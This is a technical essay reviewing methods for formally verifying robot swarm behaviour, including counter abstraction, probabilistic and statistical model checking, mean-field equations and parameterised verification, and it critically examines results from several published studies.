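In *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours* (2010), Konur, Dixon and Fisher set out to check swarms of hundreds of foraging robots. The direct approach gives each robot its own copy of the five-mode chain and combines the copies into a product with one state for every combination of modes. At the time, PRISM could handle models of up to about 10 billion states. Fourteen robots already have 6.1 billion combinations, and a fifteenth takes the total over the limit.

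Konur and colleagues instead used counter abstraction, which records how many agents are in each local state rather than which agent is in which. In the doorway model, AC and CA become the same state, "one agent away, one cleared", and the number of joint states falls from nine to six. The forbidden state becomes "two agents in the doorway", which also covers any two agents in a larger group.

The number of possible counts follows from a standard argument. Represent the N robots as a row of dots, sorted by mode, and draw a bar wherever one mode ends and the next begins. With k modes there are k − 1 bars. Every arrangement of dots and bars corresponds to exactly one set of counts, so the number of counts is the number of ways to choose which of the N + k − 1 places hold bars:

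C(N + k − 1, k − 1)

For five modes this is C(N + 4, 4).

| Robots | Joint states, 5ᴺ | Possible counts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 125 | 35 |
| 20 | 9.5 × 10¹³ | 10,626 |
| 100 | 7.9 × 10⁶⁹ | 4,598,126 |
| 500 | 3 × 10³⁴⁹ | about 2.7 billion |

Doubling a large swarm multiplies the number of possible counts by about 16, but squares the number of joint states. If the robots are identical and their chances depend only on the counts, the smaller model gives exactly the same probabilities as the full one for any question about totals. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's proof about alpha swarms of every size uses a form of counting that doesn't need a fixed total.

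Counting robots greatly reduces the number of states only when many robots share few local states. A robot running the alpha algorithm on a 5 × 5 grid has 200 local states. For three such robots, counting reduces 8,000,000 joint states to 1,353,400, roughly a sixth, but ten robots would still have about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ possible counts. Time limits also add local states in the foraging model. If each of the five modes can last 50 steps and the model must record how long each robot has been in its mode, there are 250 local states, and twenty robots have nearly 10³⁰ possible counts. When exact calculation is infeasible, researchers can estimate probabilities from sampled runs. Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt use this method alongside exhaustive checking in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Ant-Based Positionless Swarming*.

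Konur and colleagues got round this problem with a second simplification, separate from counting robots, which was to replace chance with averages. If twenty robots are searching and each has a 0.3 chance of finding food, the model moves exactly six of them to grabbing. In a real swarm with those chances, exactly six robots would find food less than one time in five. When the average isn't a whole number, the model rounds it. Each choice of swarm size and food supply then seems to produce a single run, which would explain how they could check swarms of 100 to 500 robots over 10,000 seconds.

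### How much energy the swarm keeps

In these experiments a searching or grabbing robot uses 50 units of energy per second, a homing robot 4 and a resting robot 2. Each delivered item is worth 250 units after subtracting the energy used to carry it. The swarm starts with 2 million units and every time limit is 50 seconds. At each step a grabbing robot has a 0.8 chance of getting the food and a 0.1 chance of losing it. Konur and colleagues left out collisions.

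| Situation | Property | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Constant food supply, anywhere from none to plentiful | From second 2,000 on, energy never drops below its starting level | 0.59 |
| Food gets steadily scarcer | Energy never drops below 1.9 million | 1 |
| Food gets steadily scarcer | Energy, once above 3 million, is above it at the end | 0.31 |
| Resting robots go out more readily when others bring food | From second 2,000 on, at least 10 robots are searching | 0.99 |

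Konur and colleagues let the swarm size range from 100 to 500 and the chance of finding food range from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and the formula covers all these settings together. Since each run uses averages in place of chance, the 0.59 is most likely the share of settings in which the swarm keeps its energy up, not the chance that a given swarm does. For any one swarm size and chance of finding food, the property would then either hold or not hold.

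The 0.31 has a different problem, because the formula as printed doesn't match its description. It counts a swarm that never reaches 3 million as a failure, so it gives the probability that the swarm finishes above 3 million. A low value may mean only that few swarms reached that level.

The second row is a safety property and looks like the strongest result, but it seems to depend on the rounding. Konur and colleagues omitted their equations for lack of space, but their parameters are enough to work out what the averages would be without rounding. Let p be the chance of finding food in one step. One visit to the grabbing mode in nine ends with the food lost, so a robot needs 1.125 visits, and 1.125/p steps of searching, for every item it delivers. The searching costs 56.25/p units, the grabbing 62.5 and the rest afterwards 100. The average profit per item is therefore

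250 − 100 − 62.5 − 56.25/p = 87.5 − 56.25/p

which is positive only if p is above about 0.64. In the published simulation of 100 robots, the swarm breaks even at 0.5. The gap is much wider when food gets scarcer. There p starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 every 1,000 seconds, so that by the end each item costs the swarm 475 units more than it brings in. Without rounding, 100 robots would finish with about 1.3 million units, far below the 1.9 million that they supposedly never go under.

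Rounding could well be the cause. If one robot is searching and p is 0.5, the average number of finds is 0.5. If the model rounds this up to 1, the robot always finds food at its first attempt. Some other detail of the equations may be responsible instead. Either way, the "probability 1" result holds for the rounded equations, and relying on it for real robots would be unwise without checking it without rounding.

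With fixed probabilities and no collisions, no robot in this model affects any other, so 500 robots amount to 500 separate one-robot systems and no behaviour can emerge from their interaction. The robots do interact in the version in the table's last row, where their readiness to leave the nest depends on how the others have fared. Konur, Dixon and Fisher (2012) took this further in *Analysing Robot Swarm Behaviour via Probabilistic Model Checking*. According to Dixon, they tried versions in which the chance of finding food depends on how many robots are out foraging, and checked, for instance, whether swarms above a certain size reach a given average energy in time. With the Bristol group's parameters, they got results similar to the original ones. They left out collisions, although Dixon notes that these could be included by adding an avoidance mode to every mode except resting.

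### Positions and identities

Counting removes the robots' positions from the model, but positions still affect how likely a robot is to find food or meet another robot. The Bristol group estimated those chances from geometry. Winfield explains that they assumed a circular arena with the nest in the middle, food spread evenly and robots equally likely to be anywhere. Liu and colleagues used these estimates in the group's own model, which includes collisions and doesn't round, and compared its predictions with ten simulated runs of eight robots at each of five rates of food growth. The predictions matched closely except at the lowest rate. If the food all lay in one corner, however, the estimates would be wrong, and the counts wouldn't show the error. Counts also can't express the property that the alpha algorithm failed, because whether a robot has contact depends on where it is.

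Counting also discards the robots' identities. A count can show that at least ten robots are always searching, but not whether they are the same ten while the others never leave the nest. These counts also can't express the requirement that every robot eventually gets home, because one robot stuck in the homing mode produces the same counts as a succession of robots passing through it.

Finally, the robots have to be interchangeable, and the Bristol robots no longer are once they adjust their own search and rest times. A robot that has just failed will rest longer than one that has just succeeded, though both are in the resting mode. Liu and colleagues dealt with this by grouping robots that start resting at the same moment after the same outcome, and giving each group its own time limit. *Modeling and optimization of adaptive foraging in swarm robotic systems* (Liu and Winfield, 2010) used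 the resulting model to tune the adjustment rules for maximum energy. A faulty robot would likewise need its own modes. In an exact counting model, each such distinction adds local states, and with enough local states there are again too many counts to check.

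## Flying search swarms: estimating probabilities from samples and averages

When there are too many counts to check, a modeller can estimate probabilities by sampling runs of the model or by replacing the robots with averages. Gainer and colleagues had to use sampling for a swarm of only eight small aircraft, because their model tracks where the aircraft are.

In *Ant-based swarming with positionless micro air vehicles for communication relay*, Hauert, Winkler and colleagues designed this swarm to set up emergency radio links in disaster areas. An operator launches the aircraft by hand, about one every 15 seconds. They then have 30 minutes to find a person with a phone or laptop, up to about 500 metres away, and relay messages between that person and the base. The aircraft fly at about 10 metres per second and cannot hover. Each has a compass, a speed sensor, an altimeter and a radio with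 a range of about 100 metres, but no satellite navigation or other means of finding its position. The base broadcasts a search direction at the start and a signal to land at the end. In between, each aircraft relies on its own sensors and messages from its neighbours.

### How the aircraft search without knowing where they are

Army ants mark their routes with pheromone, a scent that other ants follow. Aircraft can't leave scent in the air, so some of them act as the trail.

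1. An aircraft leaves the base on one of two headings, 60° apart. After about 100 metres it loses the base's signal and listens for an aircraft already stationed ahead.
2. If it hears nothing, it stays there and circles. It also starts broadcasting a number, its pheromone level, which begins at 0.7.
3. If it hears a stationed aircraft, it flies on and again chooses between left and right.
4. Passing aircraft raise the level of the ones they pass, and all levels fall steadily with time. An aircraft whose level reaches zero returns to the base and sets out again. Those with others stationed further out get enough extra pheromone to stay, so the chain doesn't break.

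The possible stations form a grid of junctions, and an aircraft identifies its junction by how many left and right branches it has followed. If the levels ahead are L on the left and R on the right, the basic probability of going left is

(0.75 + L)² / [(0.75 + L)² + (0.75 + R)²]

With a newly stationed aircraft on the left and none on the right, this is 2.1025/2.665, or about 0.79. Most aircraft follow the trail, but about one in five explores.

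Two routes (left-right and right-left) lead to the middle junction of the second row, so with equal pheromone everywhere, half the aircraft would end up there and a quarter at each side junction. Hauert and colleagues added a correction that gives each of the three junctions a probability of one third.

In 500 simulated deployments of 15 aircraft, the swarm found over 91% of the people it was looking for. Swarms of five found nearly half. Collisions destroyed 195 of the 7,500 aircraft launched (2.6%), which is roughly one collision for every five deployments. Hauert and colleagues thought this acceptable for a swarm that can lose members and keep working, but the swarm regularly violates the safety property "no two aircraft collide". They had not yet solved the problem of wind, which could push the whole swarm out of contact with its base.

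### What the model could answer exactly

Gainer and colleagues modelled the search as a Markov chain in PRISM, the checker used for the foraging robots. Each step lasts ten seconds, the time an aircraft takes to fly between adjacent junctions, so every aircraft is at a junction after each step. One aircraft leaves the base per step, and pheromone levels are rounded to fifths. For returning aircraft, the model stores how many are at each junction but not which ones, whereas the foraging counts left out positions as well.

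Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt, in *Probabilistic Verification of an Ant-Based Swarming Algorithm*, state that they ignore the possibility of aircraft colliding or getting lost. Their results therefore concern whether the swarm finds the person and provide no evidence about whether it flies safely.

The main PCTL query is `P=? [F≤180 reached]`, the probability that an aircraft reaches a given junction within 180 steps, or 30 minutes. The person may be at any of 18 junctions, but the grid is symmetrical, so ten queries are enough. The results for five aircraft were as follows.

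| Branches from the base | Outermost junction | Second from the edge | Third from the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.889 | 0.984 | – |
| 3 | 0.659 | 0.805 | – |
| 4 | 0.527 | 0.575 | 0.471 |
| 5 | 0.315 | 0.132 | 0.042 |

The average over all 18 junctions is 0.52, close to the result of the original simulations. But the probabilities differ greatly within the last row, where the swarm reaches an outermost junction in 32% of deployments and a central one in only 4%. Hauert and colleagues introduced their correction to prevent such unevenness, but it works only when pheromone levels are equal, and they stop being equal as soon as aircraft start following each other. The model's simplifications may also contribute to the unevenness.

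PRISM could check every run for swarms of five, six and seven aircraft. With eight, the model had too many reachable states for a computer with 196 gigabytes of memory. Gainer and colleagues instead sampled runs for larger swarms of up to 20 aircraft.

### Estimating a probability from sampled runs

Statistical model checking estimates the probability that a property holds from sampled runs, with a stated error and confidence. The tool starts each run in the initial state, picks each next state at random using the model's probabilities, and stops once it has determined whether the property holds for that run. It repeats this n times and reports the fraction of runs in which the property held. According to the PRISM manual page *Statistical Model Checking*, the sampler works directly from the model's description and never constructs the full set of states.

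The number of runs needed follows from an inequality that Okamoto proved in 1959. Let p be the true probability and p̂ the fraction observed in n independent runs. The probability that p̂ is too high by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²), and the same limit applies to its being too low. The probability of an error of at least ε in either direction is therefore at most 2e^(−2nε²). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for n gives

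n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.01 with 95% confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, so n must be at least 3.689/0.0002, which rounds up to 18,445 runs. The formula doesn't depend on the number of states, so a swarm of 20 aircraft needs no more runs than a swarm of five, although each run takes longer to simulate. Raising the confidence to 99.9% only about doubles the number of runs, but making the error ten times smaller multiplies it by a hundred.

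Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)*, point out that the bound requires more runs than necessary. An older method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, uses the exact distribution of the number of successes and gives the same guarantee with at most 9,701 runs. They also surveyed current tools and found that, of the ten that let users specify the error in advance, only two, not including PRISM, defaulted to a method that always delivers the stated confidence.

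Gainer and colleagues took 500 samples per junction to compare their model with the original simulations, and reported an average error of ±2% at 99% confidence. Okamoto's bound would guarantee only ±7.3 percentage points for each junction. PRISM's default method gives narrower intervals because it estimates the error from the variation in the sampled results, which is small when the probability is near 0 or 1. This precision is good enough for comparing two curves, and the curves agreed well for most swarm sizes. For individual junctions in swarms of more than seven, Gainer and colleagues took 4,000 samples, for which the bound gives ±2.6 points.

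Gainer and colleagues also calculated how long a swarm would take on average to find the person if it searched until it succeeded. These averages are harder to trust. The scales of the published plots run to 10 hours for five aircraft, 40 hours for seven and 4 hours for ten or twenty, and the paper doesn't explain why two extra aircraft should lengthen the search so much. The figures for ten and twenty come from samples, and a sample can miss a few extremely long searches that account for most of the true average. In an example from Budde and colleagues, a standard 95% confidence interval based on 500 runs contained the true average only about 39% of the time, because most sets of 500 runs missed a rare outcome with a large value.

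Sampling also can't check every property that exhaustive model checking can. A finite run can't settle a property such as `G F connected`, which the alpha algorithm failed, so PRISM rejects such formulas when sampling. The sampler also needs a probability for every choice. If a model leaves open which robot moves next, PRISM displays a warning and picks among the options with equal probability, so it may never try the one order that causes a failure, which an exhaustive search would find.

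In their technical report, Gainer and colleagues wrote that their checks established things that simulation alone could not. In the abstract of the published version, they claimed only that the results complement simulation. The weaker claim is fairer for swarms of eight or more, because sampling a model is itself simulation, and this model was of a simpler swarm than the original.

### Failures too rare to sample

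An estimate with an error of 0.01 is acceptable when the probability is 0.5, but useless when the probability should be one in a million. If each run fails with probability p, the probability of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5% when np is about 3, so n runs without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3/n.

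| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 500 | 1 in 167 |
| 18,445 | about 1 in 6,150 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Simulating three million runs on a computer may be feasible, but one swarm would take about 170 years to make three million real half-hour flights. That many runs can only show that the rate is no higher than one in a million. Measuring a rate of that size to within a tenth of its value takes about 384 million runs.

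Tools that estimate the error from the variation in the results are particularly unreliable here. If none of the runs fails, the results don't vary, so the formula in PRISM's manual gives an error of zero. Taken literally, this would mean that the failure is impossible.

Importance sampling is a partial remedy. The modeller changes the probabilities in the model so that failures become common, and gives each failing run a weight to correct for the change. Suppose a crash requires two independent faults, each with probability 0.001, so that one run in a million ends in a crash. The modeller raises both probabilities to 0.5, and a quarter of the runs now crash. Each crash is (0.001/0.5)² times as likely in the original model as in the altered one, so it gets a weight of 0.000004. Multiplying this weight by the fraction of runs that crash, one quarter, gives the correct probability of one in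 a million. A few thousand runs are enough to estimate it well.

The modeller has to know the original probabilities to use this method, so it cannot be applied directly to physical robots. The modeller also needs a fairly good idea of how the failure happens. If crashes can also happen in another way that the altered model makes less likely, the sample may contain none of those crashes, and the estimate will look precise but be far too low.

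### Replacing the swarm with averages

Sampling still requires simulating the whole swarm many times. The mean-field approximation replaces a large population with equations for the fraction of agents in each state. Konur and colleagues did something similar when they moved exactly six of twenty robots from searching to grabbing.

*Characterizing The Limits of Linear Modeling of Non-Linear Swarm Behaviors* (2021) explains how to derive such equations from a robot's program. Each state gets an equation for how the number of robots in it changes, and each transition into or out of the state becomes a term in that equation. For example, when two searching robots meet, both switch to avoiding a collision, so the number searching falls by two. It falls by one when a searching robot meets one that is homing or already avoiding another. If the equations don't match the observed swarm well enough,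 the modeller can add more states, though this carries the same risk as adjusting the timing in the alpha model.

Collective decisions are a good test of the method. Suppose the robots in a swarm have to agree on option A or option B. Each robot broadcasts its current choice, and a robot that hears the other option switches to it. Let a be the fraction that favour A, and let supporters of A and B broadcast at rates r and s. If any robot is equally likely to hear any other, then

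da/dt = (r − s) × a × (1 − a)

The equation includes the product a(1 − a) because a message has an effect only if it passes between robots that disagree. The same short equation describes a swarm of any size.

*Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (2025) compares equations of this kind with simulated robots. It covers this rule (direct switching) and an alternative (cross-inhibition), in which a robot that hears the opposite choice first becomes undecided. The basic equations reproduced the robots' behaviour only qualitatively, but equations adapted to the particular robots came close to the simulated numbers. The study also includes a probabilistic model for finite swarms, because the equations assume an infinitely large population.

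This assumption matters more in smaller swarms. Suppose supporters of A broadcast 10% more often than supporters of B and the swarm starts evenly split. According to the equation, A always wins. In a real swarm, each change of mind favours A with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 0.52, so B can win by chance. For N robots, the probability that B wins is 1/(1 + 1.1^(N/2)), by a standard formula for random walks.

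| Robots | Probability that B wins |
|---|---|
| 10 | 38% |
| 50 | 8.4% |
| 100 | 0.84% |
| 300 | about 1 in 1.6 million |

The equation is very accurate for 300 robots, but for ten it is wrong more than a third of the time. If both groups broadcast equally often, it eventually fails for a swarm of any size. Its right-hand side is then zero, so it predicts that an evenly split swarm will stay split forever. But a finite swarm drifts at random until all the robots agree, and they then stay in agreement because none of them hears a different opinion.

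Cross-inhibition has a tipping point. In its simplest version, with equal broadcasting rates, the gap between the two camps grows in proportion to its size, so in the equations whichever camp starts ahead always wins. In a real swarm that starts with 26 robots against 24, the first few chance encounters can reverse the lead, and the new leader may well win. Averaging over many runs doesn't help, because if half end with every robot choosing A and half with every robot choosing B, the average is an even split that no swarm ever settles on.

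Clustering causes errors even in large groups. Suppose 100 robots stand in a row and each hears only its immediate neighbours. The 50 on the left favour A and the 50 on the right favour B. The equation treats half of all messages as passing between robots that disagree. In the row, only one of the 99 neighbouring pairs disagrees, so opinions change far more slowly than the equation predicts.

The search swarm has all three problems. It has at most 20 aircraft, each receives signals only from those within about 100 metres, and an early random turn can attract the aircraft that follow. Sampling takes more computation than solving a few equations, but it is a much safer choice for a swarm like this.

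## Results that hold for any number of robots: the beta and ant coverage algorithms

Most of the exact results so far apply to a swarm of one particular size. Operators often don't know that size in advance, because they send more robots to bigger jobs and lose some during the work. Checking sizes one by one always leaves infinitely many unchecked, and a fault may first appear at 51 robots even if a checker has passed every size from 2 to 50. Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* (2015), imagine a simple rule that keeps ten flying robots in formation but fails when an eleventh joins.

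Parameterised verification means proving a property for every number of agents at once. It can also be much faster than checking a single large group. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) describes a robot system for which an ordinary model checker had not finished building the model of 90 robots after an hour. For systems of this type, a theorem shows that checking one small group is enough to determine whether the property holds for every size. Here the small group had two robots, and checking it took less than a tenth of a second.

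### Why no program can settle every case

In 1986, Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved that the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can take any agent rule and any property and always determine correctly whether the property holds for every number of agents. The difficulty comes from asking about all numbers together, since each number by itself gives a finite problem that a checker could solve with enough time and memory.

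In *Keeping a Crowd Safe*, Esparza (2014) sketches a proof that uses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells and a head that moves along it, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The head's next action depends on the symbol it reads and on which of finitely many control states the machine is in. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every machine and input, whether the machine will ever finish.

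A row of agents can represent the tape, with one agent for each cell. Each agent stores the symbol in its cell and whether the head is there, and the agent at the head also stores the control state. To move the head, that agent sends a message to its left or right neighbour. All the agents run the same small program.

If the machine finishes, it has used a finite number of cells, N. A row of N agents can reproduce the whole calculation, and one of them ends up in the "finished" state. If the machine never finishes, no agent reaches that state in a row of any length. A row that is too short for the calculation gets stuck, as in a similar construction in *Counting Abstraction for the Verification of Structured Parameterized Networks* (2025). So the safety property "no agent ever enters the finished state" holds at every size exactly when the machine never finishes. A program that could check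 this property for all sizes could also determine whether any given Turing machine finishes, which is impossible.

The property in this proof is about as simple as a safety property can be, so restricting attention to safety doesn't help by itself, but restricting how the agents communicate does. The proof requires each agent to have a definite left and right neighbour, and therefore some kind of identity. Esparza, Finkel and Mayr showed that if the agents have no identities and each message goes to everyone, a program can always determine whether some number of them could reach an unsafe state. In the worst case, however, the running time grows faster than a tower of n twos (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on).

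More expressive properties can make the problem undecidable again, even without a row of agents. The proof in *Parameterized Verification of Asynchronous Round-Based Distributed Algorithms via Reduction to Finite-Counter Systems* (2026) uses the number of agents in a particular state as a counter, and two such counters are enough to simulate a Turing machine. Timing also affects decidability. In *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring*, Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues (2017) proved that, for robots on a ring with an unknown number of positions, safety is undecidable if the robots move at independent times but decidable if they move in step.

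Researchers therefore look for restricted kinds of system in which the question can be answered, or for methods that sometimes fail to give an answer. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), for example, focuses on whether any number of agents could cause an unwanted situation, such as two of them being in a restricted area.

### Emergence as a threshold

Kouvaros and Lomuscio instead asked whether a swarm has a property once it is large enough. They call a property φ emergent if there is a number t, the emergence threshold, such that every swarm of t or more robots satisfies φ. An emergent property in this sense need not be surprising or hard to predict. The threshold also need not be the smallest one, since any larger number is also a threshold.

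In the model, the robots move in step on a square arena that wraps around at the edges. Each robot has finitely many local states, which include its position. It receives the set of actions that robots within range are taking, but not how many robots are taking each one. Any number of robots may occupy the same cell. The procedure takes such a swarm and a formula that mentions m robots, and it has three stages.

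1. **Build an abstract model.** Each state of this model records exactly what the m robots are doing and which local states contain at least one of the others. For a foraging swarm with m = 1, a state might be "robot 1 is searching, and among the rest some are resting and some are searching". The description is the same for a swarm of three and a swarm of three thousand, so one finite model covers all sizes.
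2. **Prune the runs.** The possible runs form an infinite tree, because cycles can repeat forever. But a formula with only a few nested temporal operators cannot distinguish a cycle that repeats many times from one that repeats even more often. The procedure therefore cuts off each branch before any cycle repeats too often. The limit is the number of nested temporal operators plus one.
3. **Count the robots that each branch needs.** If robots leave a local state in two different ways in the same step, at least two robots must have been there. If only one kind of move led into that state a step earlier, the branch needs an extra robot. The procedure adds up these extras along each branch, takes the largest total and adds m.

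Suppose a branch starts with some of the other robots staying in the nest while some go out to search. This takes two robots. In the next step the resting robot stays in the nest, while some searchers find food and some don't. Two kinds of move now lead out of the searching state but only one led into it, so the branch needs a third robot. Including robot 1, the total is four.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio proved that the final number is a threshold either for the property or for its negation. An ordinary check of one swarm of that size then shows which of the two it is. This doesn't contradict Apt and Kozen's result, because these swarms are much more limited. The arena has a fixed size and a robot cannot tell one neighbour from ten doing the same thing, so the swarm cannot store an unlimited tape or an exact count.

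The proof relies on the fact that adding robots never removes a possible run. An extra robot can start in the same cell as an existing one and copy its every move, and the other robots cannot detect it. So in this model, a property that must hold on every run, as every safety property must, can become false as the swarm grows but cannot become true. If it holds for 16 robots, it also holds for any smaller number down to m, and if it fails for two robots, it fails for all larger swarms. Only properties that require some run to be possible, such as "the robots are able to surround the object", can first become true above a threshold. For safety, the procedure is most useful when the swarm passes the final check, because that result covers every size.

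### The beta algorithm

Kouvaros and Lomuscio tried their method on the beta algorithm, Nembrini's successor to the alpha algorithm. In their simplified version, a robot turns 180° if fewer than β of its neighbours can still detect a robot it has just lost contact with. Otherwise, if it has gained neighbours, it makes a random 90° turn. In all other cases it drives straight. The arena is 5 × 5, the radio reaches one cell in every direction and β is 0.

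As printed, the main rule never applies under these settings, because the number of such neighbours can't be less than zero. The rule should most likely say "β or fewer", so that a robot turns back when none of its neighbours can reach the lost one. If Kouvaros and Lomuscio encoded the rule as printed, the robots never turn back, which would explain why they fail to stay together.

The property is that every robot knows that, from some point on, it will always be connected to every other robot, directly or through a chain of others. A robot "knows" something if it is true in every reachable situation consistent with the robot's local state. This property is much stronger than the alpha study's requirement that robots always regain contact.

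The procedure gave a threshold of 16. Kouvaros and Lomuscio conclude that the property is false for 16 robots and therefore for every larger swarm, so the robots cannot be relied on to form a stable cluster. They stress that neither simulation nor traditional model checking could establish this, because there are infinitely many swarms.

This seems to overstate what the threshold contributes here. If the robots may start anywhere, a failing run is easy to find by hand. One robot starts in column 0 and another in column 2, both driving north. They stay two columns apart, out of radio range, so neither ever gains or loses a neighbour and neither turns. Any number of extra robots can travel with one or the other, so the property fails for every swarm of two or more. Dixon and colleagues excluded such cases by having their robots start in contact. Here each robot's starting state is independent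 of the others', so the only way to guarantee contact would be to start all of them in one small area.

Had the property held, confirming it would have been much harder. With 25 positions and 4 headings, a robot has at least 100 local states, so 16 robots could have 100¹⁶ = 10³² joint states. A threshold reduces infinitely many checks to one, but that one may still be too large to carry out. Kouvaros and Lomuscio say that any model checker that handles knowledge can do the final check, but they report no running time and leave a software implementation of the procedure to future work.

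### Ants that cover a grid

In that model, an extra robot might shadow another forever, so it is never guaranteed to help. When robots choose at random, one is unlikely to shadow another for long, and a larger swarm can be more dependable. *Verifying Emergence of Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2018) extends emergence thresholds to such swarms, for properties of the form "with probability at least x, the goal is reached within k steps".

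All agents act at once, and what happens next depends on which actions occurred anywhere in the swarm. In a very large swarm, at least one agent will almost certainly choose each action possible at a given step. Lomuscio and Pirovano therefore built an abstract model in which every possible action occurs at every step, and calculated the probability y of reaching the goal in that model. The property is emergent if y is greater than x, and not emergent if y is less than x. If they are equal, the answer is the same as for the smallest swarm to which the formula applies.

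Finding a threshold requires knowing how large a swarm must be before we can safely assume that every possible action occurs at each of the k steps. Let P be the probability that this happens in a swarm of M agents. M is large enough if y × P is greater than x.

Take a single step with two equally likely actions. All M agents choose the first action with probability 2^(−M), and all choose the second with the same probability. The chance that both actions occur is therefore

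1 − 2 × 2^(−M) = 1 − 2^(1−M)

Seven agents give 0.984 and eight give 0.992, so eight are enough for a probability of 0.99.

For longer runs, Lomuscio and Pirovano used the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to collect a full set of coupons. Here each coupon is a complete path that one agent could follow over the k steps, and each agent draws one. If at least one agent follows each path, every possible action has occurred at every step. With n equally likely paths, the probability of a full set is

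P = 1 − C(n, 1)(1 − 1/n)^M + C(n, 2)(1 − 2/n)^M − …

The second term subtracts the cases in which a particular path is missing, the third adds back those subtracted twice, and so on. The printed algorithm incorrectly returns the smallest M for which P is at most x/y, a condition that even a tiny swarm meets. The proof requires P to be greater than x/y, and the published thresholds agree with the proof.

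Lomuscio and Pirovano tested the method on ant coverage, in which agents must visit every cell of a grid. Ant coverage models tasks such as cleaning and surveillance. Each cell stores a number that starts at zero. An ant adds one to the number in its cell, looks at the four adjacent cells and moves to the one with the lowest number, breaking ties at random. Each of these three actions takes one step. The grid wraps around, and all the ants start in the same corner cell.

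| Required probability of visiting every cell | Ants needed, 3 × 3 grid, 7 steps | Ants needed, 5 × 5 grid, 13 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 | 70 |
| 0.50 | 20 | 85 |
| 0.75 | 26 | 105 |
| 0.95 | 38 | 145 |
| 0.99 | 51 | 183 |

Lomuscio and Pirovano chose the shortest deadline for which the property is emergent, which is also the shortest physically possible. On the 3 × 3 grid, the farthest cells are two moves from the start. Two moves take six steps, and the ant marks its new cell on the seventh. On the 5 × 5 grid, the farthest cells are four moves away, which takes 12 steps, and the ant marks its new cell on the 13th. The thresholds therefore apply to a swarm that spreads out as fast as possible.

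The published thresholds are also higher than necessary. On the 3 × 3 grid, an ant first moves to one of four adjacent cells and then, if the others have spread out too, to one of two unvisited cells. This gives eight equally likely paths, and the formula with n = 8 gives the published threshold of 51. But the swarm can cover the grid without using all eight paths, as long as some ant enters each of the four adjacent cells on the first move and each of the four remaining cells on the second. An ant misses any given one of these eight cells with probability 3/4, so the probability that M ants miss at least one is at most 8 × (3/4)^M. This bound drops below 0.01 at 24 ants.

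The calculation also becomes too slow as the grid grows, because it lists all the paths and considers every subset of them. It took 2.3 seconds for the 3 × 3 grid and 81 seconds for the 5 × 5. For a 10 × 10 grid, the tool took 3.9 seconds to establish that the property is emergent for a probability of 0.25, but it timed out before finding a threshold.

Some details of the model are convenient for the proof but unrealistic. The model doesn't limit how many ants can share a cell, so the results for the 5 × 5 grid start with up to 183 ants in one corner. It also passes on only which actions occurred, not how many ants performed them, so when all 183 ants mark that corner together, the number marked on it goes up by just one.

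The method depends on the time limit. Suppose the eight agents in the earlier example make a fresh choice at every step. Both actions occur at any one step with probability 127/128, but the probability that both occur at every one of the first 100 steps is (127/128)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.46. For any fixed number of agents, this probability falls towards zero as the number of steps grows, so a threshold of this kind cannot cover a requirement that a patrolling swarm must meet forever.

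### Upper limits that hold for every size

In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano (2019) removed the time limit and let the agents take turns in any order. Since the order can affect the result, they calculated the highest probability that any order could produce. The general problem is undecidable for these swarms, so their procedure sometimes gives no answer.

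They used a coarser form of the counting that Konur and colleagues applied to foraging robots. Their model records only whether each local state contains any agents. When an agent leaves a state, the model can't determine whether others remain, so it allows both possibilities. It therefore includes every run of every swarm, along with some that no real swarm could produce. If an event has a probability of at most x in this model, the same bound holds for swarms of all but the smallest sizes, which need a separate check. If the probability in the model exceeds x, the extra runs may be the cause, so the procedure returns no verdict.

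In the foraging example, the probability that the swarm delivers two items of food within six steps is at most 0.5, no matter how many robots there are. The robots act one at a time, so six steps are six actions by the whole swarm. Designers rarely want an upper limit on the probability of success, so the method is better suited to safety, where the limit applies to the probability of failure.

The extra runs make some properties impossible to prove. For example, Lomuscio and Pirovano could not use the method to show that a swarm reaches agreement. In the abstract model, robots can keep abandoning the losing opinion forever while there is always another robot that still holds it, which could not happen in a finite swarm.

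The number of states is a more practical limit, since it can grow exponentially with the number of local states. With food up to three steps away and robots that search for up to three steps, the model has 277,593 states and takes 48 seconds to build. When the robots could search for five steps, building the model took longer than the 150-second limit. An alpha robot on a 5 × 5 grid has 200 local states, each of which could be occupied or empty, giving 2²⁰⁰ (about 10⁶⁰) combinations.

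The journal version, *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (2022), allows several types of agent in one swarm. The swarm can contain any number of agents of each type, but the list of types must be finite and fixed in advance, and each type must have finitely many local states. Robots controlled by neural networks, whose inputs vary continuously, need different methods.

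In one of its examples, adding robots to a swarm increases the danger. Robots move along a track and should stop between positions 19 and 21. Some have a position sensor that may be wrong by up to two units either way, with all five readings equally likely. They stop when the reading is 20 or more and signal the robots without sensors to stop too. At position 18, a sensor shows 20 with probability 0.2, and the robot stops too early. If n robots with sensors each take one reading there, the chance that at least one gives a false signal is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 20% for one robot and 79% for seven. Lomuscio and Pirovano likewise found that the risk rises with the number of sensing robots. Their abstract model gives an upper limit of 1, which is correct but useless as a guarantee because no probability can exceed 1.

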